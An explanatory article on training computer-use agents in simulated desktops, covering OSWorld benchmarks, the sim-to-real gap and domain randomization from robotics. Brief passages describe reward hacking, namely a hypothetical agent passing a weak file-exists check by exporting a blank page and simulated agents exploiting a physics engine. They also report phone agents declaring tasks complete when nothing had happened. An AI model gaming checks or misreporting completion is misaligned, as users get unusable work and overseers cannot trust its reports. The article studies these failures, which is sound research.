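# Environment diversity and robust behaviour in agents trained on simulated desktops

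## Computer-use agents, simulated desktops and the question of robustness

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by reading a screen and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the model operates the computer's programs until it determines that the task is complete. Anthropic started the field with a beta programme in 2024, according to Fortune (2026), and Perplexity and OpenAI now offer similar agents.

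Many of these agents learn in simulated desktops, which developers can reset at will. A simulated desktop is either a virtual machine (a complete computer running as software inside another) with real programs on it, or a set of programs written for the purpose. Each has a particular theme, window layout, set of files and set of program versions. Users' machines differ in all these respects, and an agent that does well on average may still fail every time on some of them.

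### One task, from screenshot to check

OSWorld, the standard test of desktop agents, contains many tasks that a person could finish in a minute or two. One such task is "Change the first two paragraphs to double line spacing," which appears in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), an account of repairs to the test by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains it.

Before the agent starts, the environment restores a saved snapshot of the virtual machine, with the document open in a word processor. The agent then receives the instruction and a screenshot. It first has to find where the first paragraph begins and the second ends. Finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to is called grounding. The agent then outputs one action, such as a drag from one pair of pixel coordinates to another. The environment performs the drag and returns a new screenshot with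 the two paragraphs highlighted. The next three actions open a formatting menu, choose double spacing and save the file. A careful agent checks the result before it declares the task complete.

At that point a script reads the spacing stored in the document and returns a pass or a fail, regardless of the route the agent took. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), which describes the test's protocol in detail, adds that a run also ends if a program crashes or the agent exhausts a fixed budget of steps. Along with the screenshot, some agents receive an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, menus and text fields on display.

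An empty line separates the two paragraphs in this task. An agent that selects both paragraphs together also double-spaces the empty line, while an agent that formats them one at a time leaves it alone. Both have done what the user wanted, and XLANG Lab cites this as a case where too narrow a check can mark correct work as wrong.

### The decision process, and what tells one desktop from another

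Researchers describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the version in current use, as part of a survey of the environments in which such agents learn.

The *state*, s, is everything true of the machine at one moment, including the text of the document, the contents of the clipboard and the files in unopened folders. The agent receives only an *observation*, o, which here is a screenshot, so any part of the state that the screenshot leaves out is hidden from it. An *action*, a, is a click, a keystroke, a scroll or a drag. The *transition* function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after an action. It is probabilistic because the same click may bring up a page in one second or in four. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened. In a task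 like the one above, it is 1 if the final check passes and 0 if it fails.

One screenshot rarely shows what has already happened, so the agent relies on its *history*, h, the sequence of everything it has seen and done so far. Its *policy*, π(a | h), maps that history to a probability for each possible next action. For these agents, the policy is the trained model itself, which outputs actions as text that other software turns into clicks and keystrokes.

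So far the scheme describes a single desktop. To compare several, let ξ stand for the environment parameters, the settings that distinguish one desktop from another. A dark theme changes only the observations, and different stored files change the starting state. A new version of the word processor that moves line spacing to another menu changes both what the agent sees and what a given click does. Let J(π, ξ) be the probability that policy π passes the check on desktop ξ. An ordinary benchmark score is an average of J over whichever tasks and desktops the test happens to include.

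Response time also belongs in ξ. In another OSWorld task, the agent must copy an image to the cursor's position in a document. The set-up script positions the cursor by pressing the down-arrow key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. If the word processor has not finished loading, the cursor ends up in the wrong place and the task is spoiled before the agent has done anything. XLANG Lab found that the program took a full minute to open on first launch on some cloud machines, and that scores correlated with the speed of the computer running the test. The set-up script was at fault in this case, but an agent that clicks without waiting can run into the same problem.

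The agent is never told ξ. It has to infer the relevant parts from what appears on the screen, or act in a way that works whatever ξ is.

### Why training uses simulation, and the two main methods

Training on computers that people are using would be slow, risky and hard to score. Li and colleagues list cost, safety and data privacy among the obstacles, and add that nobody can replay a real situation exactly. A half-trained agent will sooner or later delete the wrong folder or send the wrong email. In a virtual machine, restoring a snapshot undoes the damage and gives the next attempt an identical start. Many copies can also run at once. By running up to 50 environments in parallel, XLANG Lab cut a full pass through its test from more than ten hours to minutes. Because a script checks the outcome, an agent can make thousands of attempts unsupervised.

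Good checks take a lot of work, however. XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release in April 2024, and still collected about 300 reports of faults over the next 15 months. A team of about ten people took roughly two months to fix them. There is also the reality gap, the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and in the real setting.

One of the two main ways developers train agents in these environments is imitation. They collect trajectories (complete records of the observations and actions in a run) from people or a stronger model. They then train the agent to assign a high probability to each recorded action, given the history before it. In July 2025, XLANG Lab attributed the success of the leading models mainly to extensive human trajectory data. One limitation is that recordings of smooth, successful runs contain few examples of wrong clicks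 and how to recover from them.

The other method is reinforcement learning with a checked outcome. The model attempts the task itself, the script scores the result, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization, one common algorithm that Li and colleagues describe, compares several attempts at the same task. If the model succeeds in two of eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure a weight of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The update pushes the model towards the actions in the two successes and away from those in the six failures.

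If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcomes. A desktop so unfamiliar that the agent never succeeds on it therefore contributes no more to this kind of training than one the agent has already mastered. Adding unfamiliar desktops to the training set does not by itself help the agent learn more.

Both methods improve the agent's average performance across the training desktops. An agent can raise that average substantially by getting better at common arrangements while still doing very poorly on a rare one.

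### OSWorld and its successor

The original OSWorld has 369 tasks, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the project's official page. They involve web and desktop applications, file handling and jobs that span several programs. Most run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. A configuration file prepares each task's starting state, and an evaluation script checks the end state. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly, so testers may drop them and run the other 361. On release, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. The model struggled mainly with grounding and with knowing how the software worked.

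Models have since passed the human figure. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results on the repaired version of the test. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% in July 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% that October. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, the best result for a single model working only through the screen. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which wraps models in a larger workflow and can also run code, scored 90.2%. Most entries, including these last two, come from a single run.

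With the original test nearly saturated, its makers released a much harder one in June 2026. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes 108 workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the old tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF tutorial, finding the right amount in messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and responding to a message that arrives halfway through. The environment includes 31 websites that the testers host themselves so that pages do not change between runs, and a simulated user whom the agent can ask for missing information.

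Scoring also changed, and each task now has an average of 27 checkpoints. A task counts as fully completed only if the agent passes all of them, while the partial score gives credit for the share passed. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, compared with 83.5% on the older test. *OSWORLD 2.0* traces the failures to agents losing track of constraints, missing updates and skipping verification, and clicking in the right place was no longer the main difficulty.

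Scores have risen quickly since then. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial and 41.7% full completion, GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% partial and Gemini 4 Argon at 69.2% partial. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the test, has a leaderboard on its *OSWorld 2.0* page that puts Claude Opus 5 first with 44.33% full completion. These figures are hard to compare directly because Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run, while OpenAI and Google used only an offline subset of the tasks. Snorkel AI also has a second entry for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with 31.43%. The test's June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, which may account for some of that 13-point gap.

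The new test is longer and harder than the old one, but that doesn't make it more varied. Each workflow still starts from one prepared workspace, so a high score shows that an agent can do long jobs in the arrangement the testers chose.

### Robust competence and brittleness

Robust competence is success across the conditions an agent will meet, including conditions that did not vary in training. Brittleness is failure caused by a change that leaves the task itself the same.

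Suppose an office program exists in ten equally common versions. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every version, while Agent B always succeeds on nine of them and never on the tenth. Both average 90%. Agent A is somewhat unreliable, but only Agent B is brittle to changes in version, because Agent A's failures have nothing to do with the version.

The difference matters most to whoever has the tenth version. That person can retry with agent A and, if the failures are independent, will succeed at least once in three attempts 99.9% of the time, but will never succeed with agent B. Measures such as pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, show this difference. Averaged over the ten versions, pass@3 is 99.9% for agent A and still 90% for agent B. The other nine users in ten are better off with agent B, which will complete ten jobs in a row for them every time, while agent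 A will do so only about 35% of the time.

A tester can easily miss this difference. If the tester draws a version at random for each attempt and records only pass or fail, the two agents produce statistically identical results, however long the test runs. A single attempt has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both agents, but all of it comes from differences between attempts on the same version for agent A and from differences between versions for agent B. To separate the two, the tester has to record which version each attempt used. Testing on only one version can be even more misleading, because on any of the nine good versions the brittle agent B scores 100% and agent A scores 90%.

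An agent's failure after a website changes shows brittleness only if the task can still be done. XLANG Lab found that one website in its test had removed the button for exporting results as a file. Failing to export the file from that site is not brittleness, but it would have been if the site had only moved the button to another menu.

Training on many varied desktops might produce agents like A, better ones, or mostly agents like B with a good average. This is an empirical question, and the evidence for software is still early. Li and colleagues found that researchers have established ways to evaluate whether a training environment is correct, but have done much less work on how to measure its diversity or how closely it matches the real environment.

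Roboticists have worked on this problem for longer. They train policies in physics simulators and then run them on real machines, whose friction, weight and cameras never quite match the simulated ones. In the notation above, they train on one set of values of ξ and need the policy to succeed at a value outside it. Anyone who trains an agent on simulated desktops and releases it onto other people's computers is in the same position. The parallel is imperfect, because a policy may tolerate a small error in friction, whereas a menu either contains a command or does not. Software also has an advantage that no physics simulator has, because a simulated desktop can run the same program that the user runs.

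## How simulators differ from the world, for robots and for desktops

The size of the reality gap depends on the policy as well as on the simulator. Let ξ_sim be the parameters of the simulated desktop and ξ_real those of the computer on which the agent will work. The gap for a policy π is

G(π) = J(π, ξ_sim) − J(π, ξ_real).

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) gives a definition of this kind for robots, and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents. Roboticists usually take J to be the expected return, the average total reward a policy collects. For a pass-or-fail task, this is the success rate. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks in the simulator and 60% on users' computers has a gap of 20 points. If the simulator is harder than the world, the gap is negative.

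Two agents trained in the same simulator can lose very different amounts of performance on real desktops. An agent that finds a button by its label is unaffected when the button moves, while one that has learned the button's coordinates may fail every time.

### How optimization widens the gap

Training searches for the policy with the highest score in the simulator. A policy can score well because it does the task well or because it benefits from an error in the simulator, and the score doesn't show which. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which simulated agents gained an unexpected advantage by exploiting the physics engine.

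One might hope that a simulator whose errors cancel out on average would be safe. It isn't, as Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, show. Suppose a developer trains on n environments, drawn at random from the same distribution as the real ones, and let Ĵₙ(π) be the policy's mean score on those n. The *simulation optimization bias* is

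bₙ = E[max_π Ĵₙ(π)] − max_π E[J(π, ξ)] ≥ 0.

The first term is the average score that training reaches. The second is the best score that any single policy can achieve over the whole distribution. The first can't be smaller than the second, because its policy is chosen after the environments are drawn and can suit those particular environments.

In a made-up example, a program exists in two equally common versions, and the agent can follow one of three policies. Using the toolbar always works on version 1 and never on version 2, and using a keyboard shortcut does the reverse. Searching the menus works 70% of the time on both. If the developer trains on one desktop drawn at random, training selects whichever of the toolbar or the shortcut works there, and the measured success rate is 100%. The best policy for users as a whole is the menu search, at 70%, so the bias is 30 points. Users get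 50%, because the chosen policy fails on the other version. The 50-point gap between measured and actual success therefore consists of 30 points of optimism and 20 points lost by picking the wrong policy.

Two desktops drawn at random have the same version half the time, and the training score is then 100% again. Otherwise the menu search scores best, at 70%. The average training score is therefore 85%, so the bias falls to 15 points. With three desktops it falls to 7.5. Muratore, Gienger and Peters prove that in general the first term never rises as n grows, which is one argument for domain randomization. The proof assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution as the training machines. If users have a third version that the developer never samples, drawing more desktops with the first two will not reveal the problem.

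### An early test with a small robot

Roboticists knew of the problem long before they had this formula. In 1992 Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave so differently from simulated ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) quote this warning in *Noise and The Reality Gap* and report an experiment on how far careful simulation could prevent such failures.

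They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors, and built a simulation of it from measurements of the real machine. They then evolved neural networks to control the simulated robot. In each run, they started with 64 random networks and bred the more successful ones over 1,000 evaluations. The two tasks were to move around an arena without hitting anything and to drive towards a lamp. For each task, they ran evolution five times with no noise in the simulated sensors and motors, five times with the noise level they had measured on the real robot, and five times with double that level. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

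On obstacle avoidance, the average mark was 6.2 with no noise, 8.0 with the measured noise and 6.8 with double noise. On light seeking, the marks were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. Each average covers only five networks, and the experimenters assigned the marks subjectively, but individual cases show how noise in the simulation can help. One network evolved without noise circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees at each wall. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit and ran into things, because the network ignored the sensors on one side. With noise in the simulation, such a strategy scores badly, so evolution favours strategies that tolerate inexact turns.

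Too much simulated noise also caused a failure. One light seeker had a sensor on each side, and when it faced the lamp directly, both readings were slightly too weak to drive it forwards. In the double-noise simulation, random fluctuations pushed both readings over the threshold often enough to keep it moving. On the real robot they rarely did, and it jittered from side to side. The evolved controller depended on the noise, just as others had depended on exact turns. Adding variation to a simulation only helps if the real world varies in a similar way. Jakobi and colleagues also acknowledge that the Khepera was an easy case, with very accurate motors and simple surroundings.

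### The gap by component

Liu, Chen and colleagues sort the causes of the gap by part of the decision process: observation, action, transition and reward. Their work is a research agenda with no new experiments, but the sorting helps test designers because they can disturb each part separately.

*Observation.* A simulated camera often delivers a perfect picture, or even the complete state of the simulated world, while a real one adds noise and glare and can't see behind objects. A screenshot has no such noise, but a user can change the display scaling, which may move a button from 400 pixels from the left edge and 300 from the top to 600 and 450. An agent that remembers the old position will click on empty space. Scaling also changes what a click at a given point does, so the components overlap somewhat.

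An agent's observation also includes the language of its instructions. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of agents that call software tools. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but then filled in a value in Chinese where the software accepted only English. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although far less Igbo text exists to train on. This suggests that poor comprehension was not the main cause of the errors.

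Most simulators apply a command instantly, according to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, but real motors respond after a delay. The desktop equivalent is a click that arrives late or that a busy program drops. If the click was meant to open a new window, the text the agent types next goes into the old one.

*Transition.* Friction is hard to model, and Muratore, Ramos and colleagues note that simulators often underestimate it. A motor command that moves the simulated robot may be too weak to move the real one. On a desktop, the same kind of difference comes from slow or failing services. Saving to a cloud folder may succeed every time in training and then time out on a hotel network. An agent that has never seen a save fail has had no reason to learn to check whether its files were saved.

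Jakobi and colleagues rewarded their robot for driving fast and straight. They dropped an explicit reward for keeping away from objects, because a robot in a cluttered arena has to avoid them to keep going. In an empty arena, the same reward would teach very little about avoidance. Checkers for desktop tasks can also leave out part of what the task requires. If a script tests only whether a file called "report.pdf" exists, an agent can pass by exporting a blank page. Reinforcement learning on that check makes blank pages more likely, which raises the agent's score in the simulator without giving the user a usable report.

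### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

A virtual machine that runs the user's own program, with the same version, settings and files, reproduces that program's behaviour exactly. A physics simulator only approximates the world, even when its parameters are measured accurately. *AndroidWorld* (2024), a widely used test of phone agents, also runs real apps, on an emulated phone (a phone's operating system running on an ordinary computer). Developers lose this advantage when they write imitation programs for training, since an imitation mail program, for example, can behave differently from the original.

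When a simulated desktop runs the same program as a real one, the differences are in everything around the program. A fresh virtual machine has no mailbox with twelve years of messages and no colleague editing the same spreadsheet. Its passwords don't expire, its programs stay at one version, and it usually has a fast network and no pop-ups.

A simulator can also differ from the world in its mix of tasks. Suppose an agent completes 95% of simple formatting jobs and 40% of jobs that involve several programs. It would complete 84% of jobs on a test with four formatting jobs for every multi-program job, but only 67.5% in an office where the two kinds are equally common, even if every program behaved identically in both places.

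Software also changes in jumps. A robot that copes with friction coefficients of 0.2 and 0.4 will probably cope with 0.3, because a small change in friction usually has a small effect on the motion, with exceptions such as the point at which a foot starts to slip. A developer who knows versions 7.1 and 7.3 of a program can infer much less about version 7.2, which may have moved a command or removed it. A change can even reverse the effect of an action. If an update swaps the "Save" and "Discard" buttons in a dialog box, clicking in the same place as before discards the user's work. Regional settings can also change what an action does. Typing "1,500" into a spreadsheet enters fifteen hundred under American settings and one and a half under German ones.

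This makes it hard to bound the gap by measuring how much two desktops differ, as an engineer might with friction. But software usually labels its changes. An agent can read the word "Discard" before it clicks, whereas a robot has to push something to find out how slippery it is. A computer-use agent that reads the screen at every step could therefore handle a change it never met in training.

### Disturbed phones

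Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, tested whether current agents do this. They took the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld and placed software between the agent and the emulated phone that could disturb either side in 24 ways. Some disturbances change the display, for example by applying a dark theme or a different pixel density. Others delay or drop the agent's actions or freeze the app, and others interrupt the task with advertisements, permission requests and notifications. Each task received one fixed disturbance, the same for every agent, and kept its original goal and final check.

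The study tested eight openly available agents with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Success rates for the six GUI-Owl agents fell by 13 to 25 percentage points under disturbance. The largest drop, about 36 points for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is less certain because the undisturbed score comes from its developers' own paper.

| Agent | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% |
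| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7% | 41.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% |

The ranking of the agents changed too, with the smallest of the three models moving from last to first. Its lead is only six tasks in a single run, so it could be chance. Some roboticists measure the correlation between simulated and real scores as well as the gap, because a simulator that overstated every score by the same amount would still show which agent was best.

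Liu, Da and colleagues conclude that display changes did the most damage overall and disturbed actions the least. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B was an exception, losing 14 points to display changes, 20 to disturbed actions and 26 to interruptions. The ranking also depends on how strongly each kind of disruption was applied, and a higher rate of dropped actions might have changed it. The layer dropped each action with 8% probability, so a 20-step task would lose at least one action 81% of the time, but agents tend to repeat a tap that had no visible effect and so recover by default.

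Three disturbances lowered the success of all six GUI-Owl models. A message notification cut their average success rate from 73% to 13%, a more compact display from 59% to 12.5%, and a temporary freeze from 69% to 47%. The notification result seems to be based on five tasks, since every score is a multiple of 20%. The compact display result is perhaps more troubling, because the pixel density was only reduced to 85% of normal, well within the range an ordinary user might choose.

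Recordings of failed runs show that after a display change, agents tapped where a button used to be and then repeated the tap, sometimes dozens of times. After a dropped action, some carried on as if it had worked and declared the task complete on a screen that had never changed. In one run, a security warning appeared while GUI-Owl-32B was working on a task to record an audio clip. It followed the warning into the security settings and never returned to the task. Other agents closed the pop-up correctly but then lost track of the task.

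Liu, Da and colleagues then added a step in which the model checks for these four problems before each action. With GUI-Owl-7B, failures fell from 60 to 50 on the disturbed tasks and from 44 to 35 on the undisturbed ones. The difference between the two shrank only from 16 tasks to 15, so the check made the agent more competent in general without making it much less sensitive to disturbance.

None of these figures directly measures the reality gap. The phones were emulated, and the researchers chose the disturbances without estimating how often people meet them. If a notification interrupts one task in ten, a 60-point drop on those tasks lowers the average by 6 points. But someone who prefers a compact display uses it for every task, so the full drop applies. The agents were also much weaker than the best commercial ones, which may be less affected.

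### Simulated users

Some environments, such as OSWorld 2.0, also simulate the person giving the instructions. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much results differ between simulated and real users. They used τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks and compared the results with those of 31 language models playing the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

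The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. These simulated customers were easier to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to complain less when the agent made a mistake. An agent trained with them would get little practice at asking for a missing order number. The agent succeeded less often with four models built to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions.

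Participants' own judgements often differed from the test's automatic check. Of the conversations that passed the check, participants rated 33% as unsuccessful or only partly successful, and of those that failed, they rated 70.6% as successful. Neither measure is perfect, since a customer can be happy with a booking that contains an error, and later audits found faults in some of the test's tasks and checks. Still, with this much disagreement, raising the automatic score might do little for customers.

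Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers understated the agent's success on some tasks and overstated it on others. They selected 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carry them out with a GPT-4o agent. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. The first result is partly a selection effect, because an agent that can do a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and a score of zero can only rise.

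Changing the model that played the customer also changed the same agent's success rate on the full set of shop tasks, from 67.0% to 75.9%. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were less predictive for the second group. The user therefore belongs in ξ along with the theme and the program version, and testing with one simulated customer samples only a single draw from the possible users.

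Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) describes a similar method for robots, which does most of its searching in a fast, partly accurate simulator and uses slow trials on the real robot to learn where the simulator is inaccurate.

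## Domain randomization in robotics

In the Khepera experiment, random noise in the simulated sensors and motors put controllers that relied on exact turns at a disadvantage. Domain randomization extends this idea to the simulator's own settings, such as the weight of an object, the friction of a table or the colour of a wall. Developers train the policy on thousands of different, inaccurate simulations and hope that it will handle the real world as it would another simulation.

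In 1997 Jakobi proposed that a controller that succeeds reliably in a noisy enough simulation will work on the real robot, however inaccurate the simulation is. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues quote this hypothesis in their history of domain randomization, which became popular with the rise of deep learning. Later experiments support the weaker claim that randomization can let policies trained in crude simulators work on real robots, but that success depends heavily on what developers vary and by how much.

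### The procedure and its objective

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, set out the basic version in these steps:

1. The developer chooses which parameters to vary and sets a lowest and a highest value for each.
2. At the start of each episode (one attempt at the task), the program draws a value for every parameter uniformly from its range. Together, these values make up ξ.
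3. The simulator builds an environment with those values, and the policy attempts the task there.
4. The training algorithm updates the policy to increase its expected return, and the next episode begins with a new ξ.

The reward stays the same throughout. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) points out that developers can easily add domain randomization to existing reinforcement learning programs, because the only addition is the random draw.

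Most developers keep ξ fixed within an episode. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues give the example of a stack of cubes. If the cubes changed size during an episode, neighbouring cubes would overlap or lose contact, and the stack would move in ways that no real stack does. Delays and sensor noise can change at every step because they also do on real machines.

Formally, training looks for the policy that achieves

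max_π E_{ξ∼p}[J(π, ξ)],

where p is the distribution from which the program draws the parameters. This is an average over the training environments. It puts no special weight on the worst case and no weight at all on anything outside the ranges.

In a made-up example, a robot carries a cup across a floor at a constant speed v. It spills if v exceeds a limit ξ, which depends on the floor and which the robot can't observe. Its return is v if it doesn't spill and zero if it does. In training, ξ is uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 1.2 metres per second. For any speed in that range, the average return is v(1.2 − v)/0.8, which is highest at 0.6 metres per second. The trained robot therefore spills on every floor with a limit below 0.6, a quarter of the floors in training, and its average return is 0.45.

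A developer who cared most about the worst floor would maximize min_ξ J(π, ξ) instead. The resulting robot would move at 0.4 metres per second and never spill in training, but its average return would be slightly lower, at 0.4. On a real floor with a limit of 0.3 metres per second, both robots would spill every time.

*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states the hypothesis behind domain randomization as p(ξ_real) > 0, meaning that the real world is one of the environments that could be sampled in training. A trained policy can still fail in the real world, because a rarely sampled environment has little effect on the average performance that training optimizes.

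### Randomized images

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) used only simulated images to train a small drone to fly along corridors with one camera. They simulated corridors with nine floor plans and randomized the wall textures, lighting and furniture. A neural network estimated how well the drone would keep clear of obstacles if it flew towards each of 41 × 41 positions in the camera image.

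In two university buildings, the drone flew 219 metres and had 10 collisions. A version without the reinforcement learning stage had 20 over about the same distance. But both versions trained on randomized corridors, so this comparison doesn't test randomization.

To test it, Sadeghi and Levine took 620 images in the same buildings and had several networks mark the free space in each. A network trained with random textures and lighting did better than one trained on the same nine floor plans with fixed textures and lighting. It also did better than a network trained on a realistic scan of a hallway in one of the test buildings. The scan had much less varied layouts, which may partly explain that network's poor result. The fixed-texture network trained on the same floor plans as the randomized one, so its lower accuracy is better evidence for randomization.

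The drone still crashed into a reflective glass door. The training corridors contained nothing like it, and random wall textures did not prepare the network for a surface that showed the corridor behind the drone.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the method could also be precise by training networks to locate a small object on a table from a single webcam image. The simulated scenes had up to ten other objects, random lights and slightly different camera positions, and every surface had a random plain colour, gradient or checked pattern. The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real images of eight shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. That was accurate enough for a robot arm to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes. *Domain Randomization for Active Pose Estimation* (2019)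 later reduced the error to less than 0.6 cm by letting the robot interact with the objects.

Tobin and colleagues then varied the number of textures while keeping the training set at 10,000 images. The error rose significantly with fewer than 1,000 textures. With 1,000 textures, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000. So when data was scarce, new textures helped more than new arrangements of the objects.

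In another test, the training scenes contained only the target object. This raised the error only from 1.3 cm to 1.5 cm when the target stood alone on the table at test time, but from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm when other objects were present. Testing with single objects alone would have missed nearly all of this loss.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, reports an even larger effect. A vision network trained without randomization estimated the cube's orientation to within 4 degrees in simulation, but its average error on real images was 129 degrees, about what random guessing would give. With randomization, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

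Tobin's checked patterns help even though they look nothing like a real laboratory. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, argue that random changes don't have to be realistic, provided that they affect things that also vary in reality. If the table has a different colour in every episode, its colour no longer predicts anything, and the network learns to ignore it. The changes must not affect anything the task depends on. If the robot has to reach a red target, randomizing the target's colour removes the information it needs.

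Realistic rendering may still help. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues cite a study by Alghonaim and Johns that found a strong correlation between rendering quality and how well vision-based policies transferred to the real world.

### Randomized physics

The colour of a wall has no effect on which action is best, so one policy can in principle be perfect for every colour. Friction does affect the best action, because a push that is right for a rough table is too hard for a smooth one. A policy trained with random friction must either compromise or work out from experience which table it is dealing with. Implausible values are also riskier for physical properties than for colours. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues know of no evidence that physically impossible settings, such as negative masses, are useful, and such settings can make the simulation unstable.

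Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction and the time between actions, and made little effort to calibrate the simulator. Training used about 100 million simulated steps, or roughly 46 days of continuous pushing, and took about eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

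On the real arm, a policy trained without randomization failed in all ten trials. A randomized policy without memory succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and one with a memory of earlier steps succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. The policy with memory did equally well after the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how the puck slid.

The policy trained without randomization failed every time on the real robot, even though it had succeeded 51% of the time across the randomized simulations.

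Peng and colleagues also trained policies that each had one source of variation removed. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with the arm's masses fixed, 48% with puck friction fixed, 29% with the time between actions fixed, and 25% without sensor noise. Each figure comes from only 12 to 27 trials, so the order is uncertain. Still, the two largest drops came from removing timing variation and sensor noise, which a developer might have left out if they thought of pushing mainly as a matter of weight and friction.

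### Choosing the ranges

A training range that is too narrow can leave out real conditions, but widening it too far can make the policy worse in the conditions it will actually meet. If the developer of the cup-carrying robot had chosen a narrower range of limits, from 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second, the robot would have learned to move at 0.8 and would never have spilled in training. On a real floor with a limit of 0.7, however, it would spill every time. The range from 0.4 to 1.2 covers that floor, but it also slows the robot to 0.6 on every floor, including the many where 0.8 is safe.

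*Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) describes the same conflict. The randomization range has to be wide enough to include something like the real robot, but a network of limited capacity has to succeed across that whole range.

Developers have resolved this conflict very differently. Peng and colleagues varied the damping in the arm's joints from a fifth of the default to 20 times the default. *TRANSIC* (2024), a more recent study, varied joint damping by at most 1% but varied the robot's mass by 50% in either direction. Its robot also learns from corrections while operating in the real world, which may make wide coverage in simulation less important.

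With many parameters, moderate ranges can still produce extreme environments. If a program draws 95 parameters independently, and each has a 10% chance of landing in the outer tenth of its range, an average environment has nine or ten such values and only about one in 22,000 has none. The policy therefore trains almost entirely on robots that are unusual in several ways at once. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so Muratore, Ramos and colleagues recommend starting with a small set known to matter.

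Some values in a range may also make the task impossible. Mehta and colleagues used a simple game in which the agent has to land a spacecraft, and initially varied its engine strength from 6 to 20. Below about 8, the craft always hit the ground too fast, so under uniform sampling about a seventh of the training episodes would have been nearly impossible to win.

Developers often choose randomization ranges by trial and error. According to *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, they usually train a policy, test it on the real robot and adjust the ranges. The ranges then contain information about that particular robot, even if the policy never trained on real data.

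That information can go out of date. In earlier work, OpenAI spent months adjusting the ranges for a robot hand that turned a block to one requested orientation after another. The hand averaged 18.8 turns in a row. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the same policy after changes to the hardware, it averaged only 4.0.

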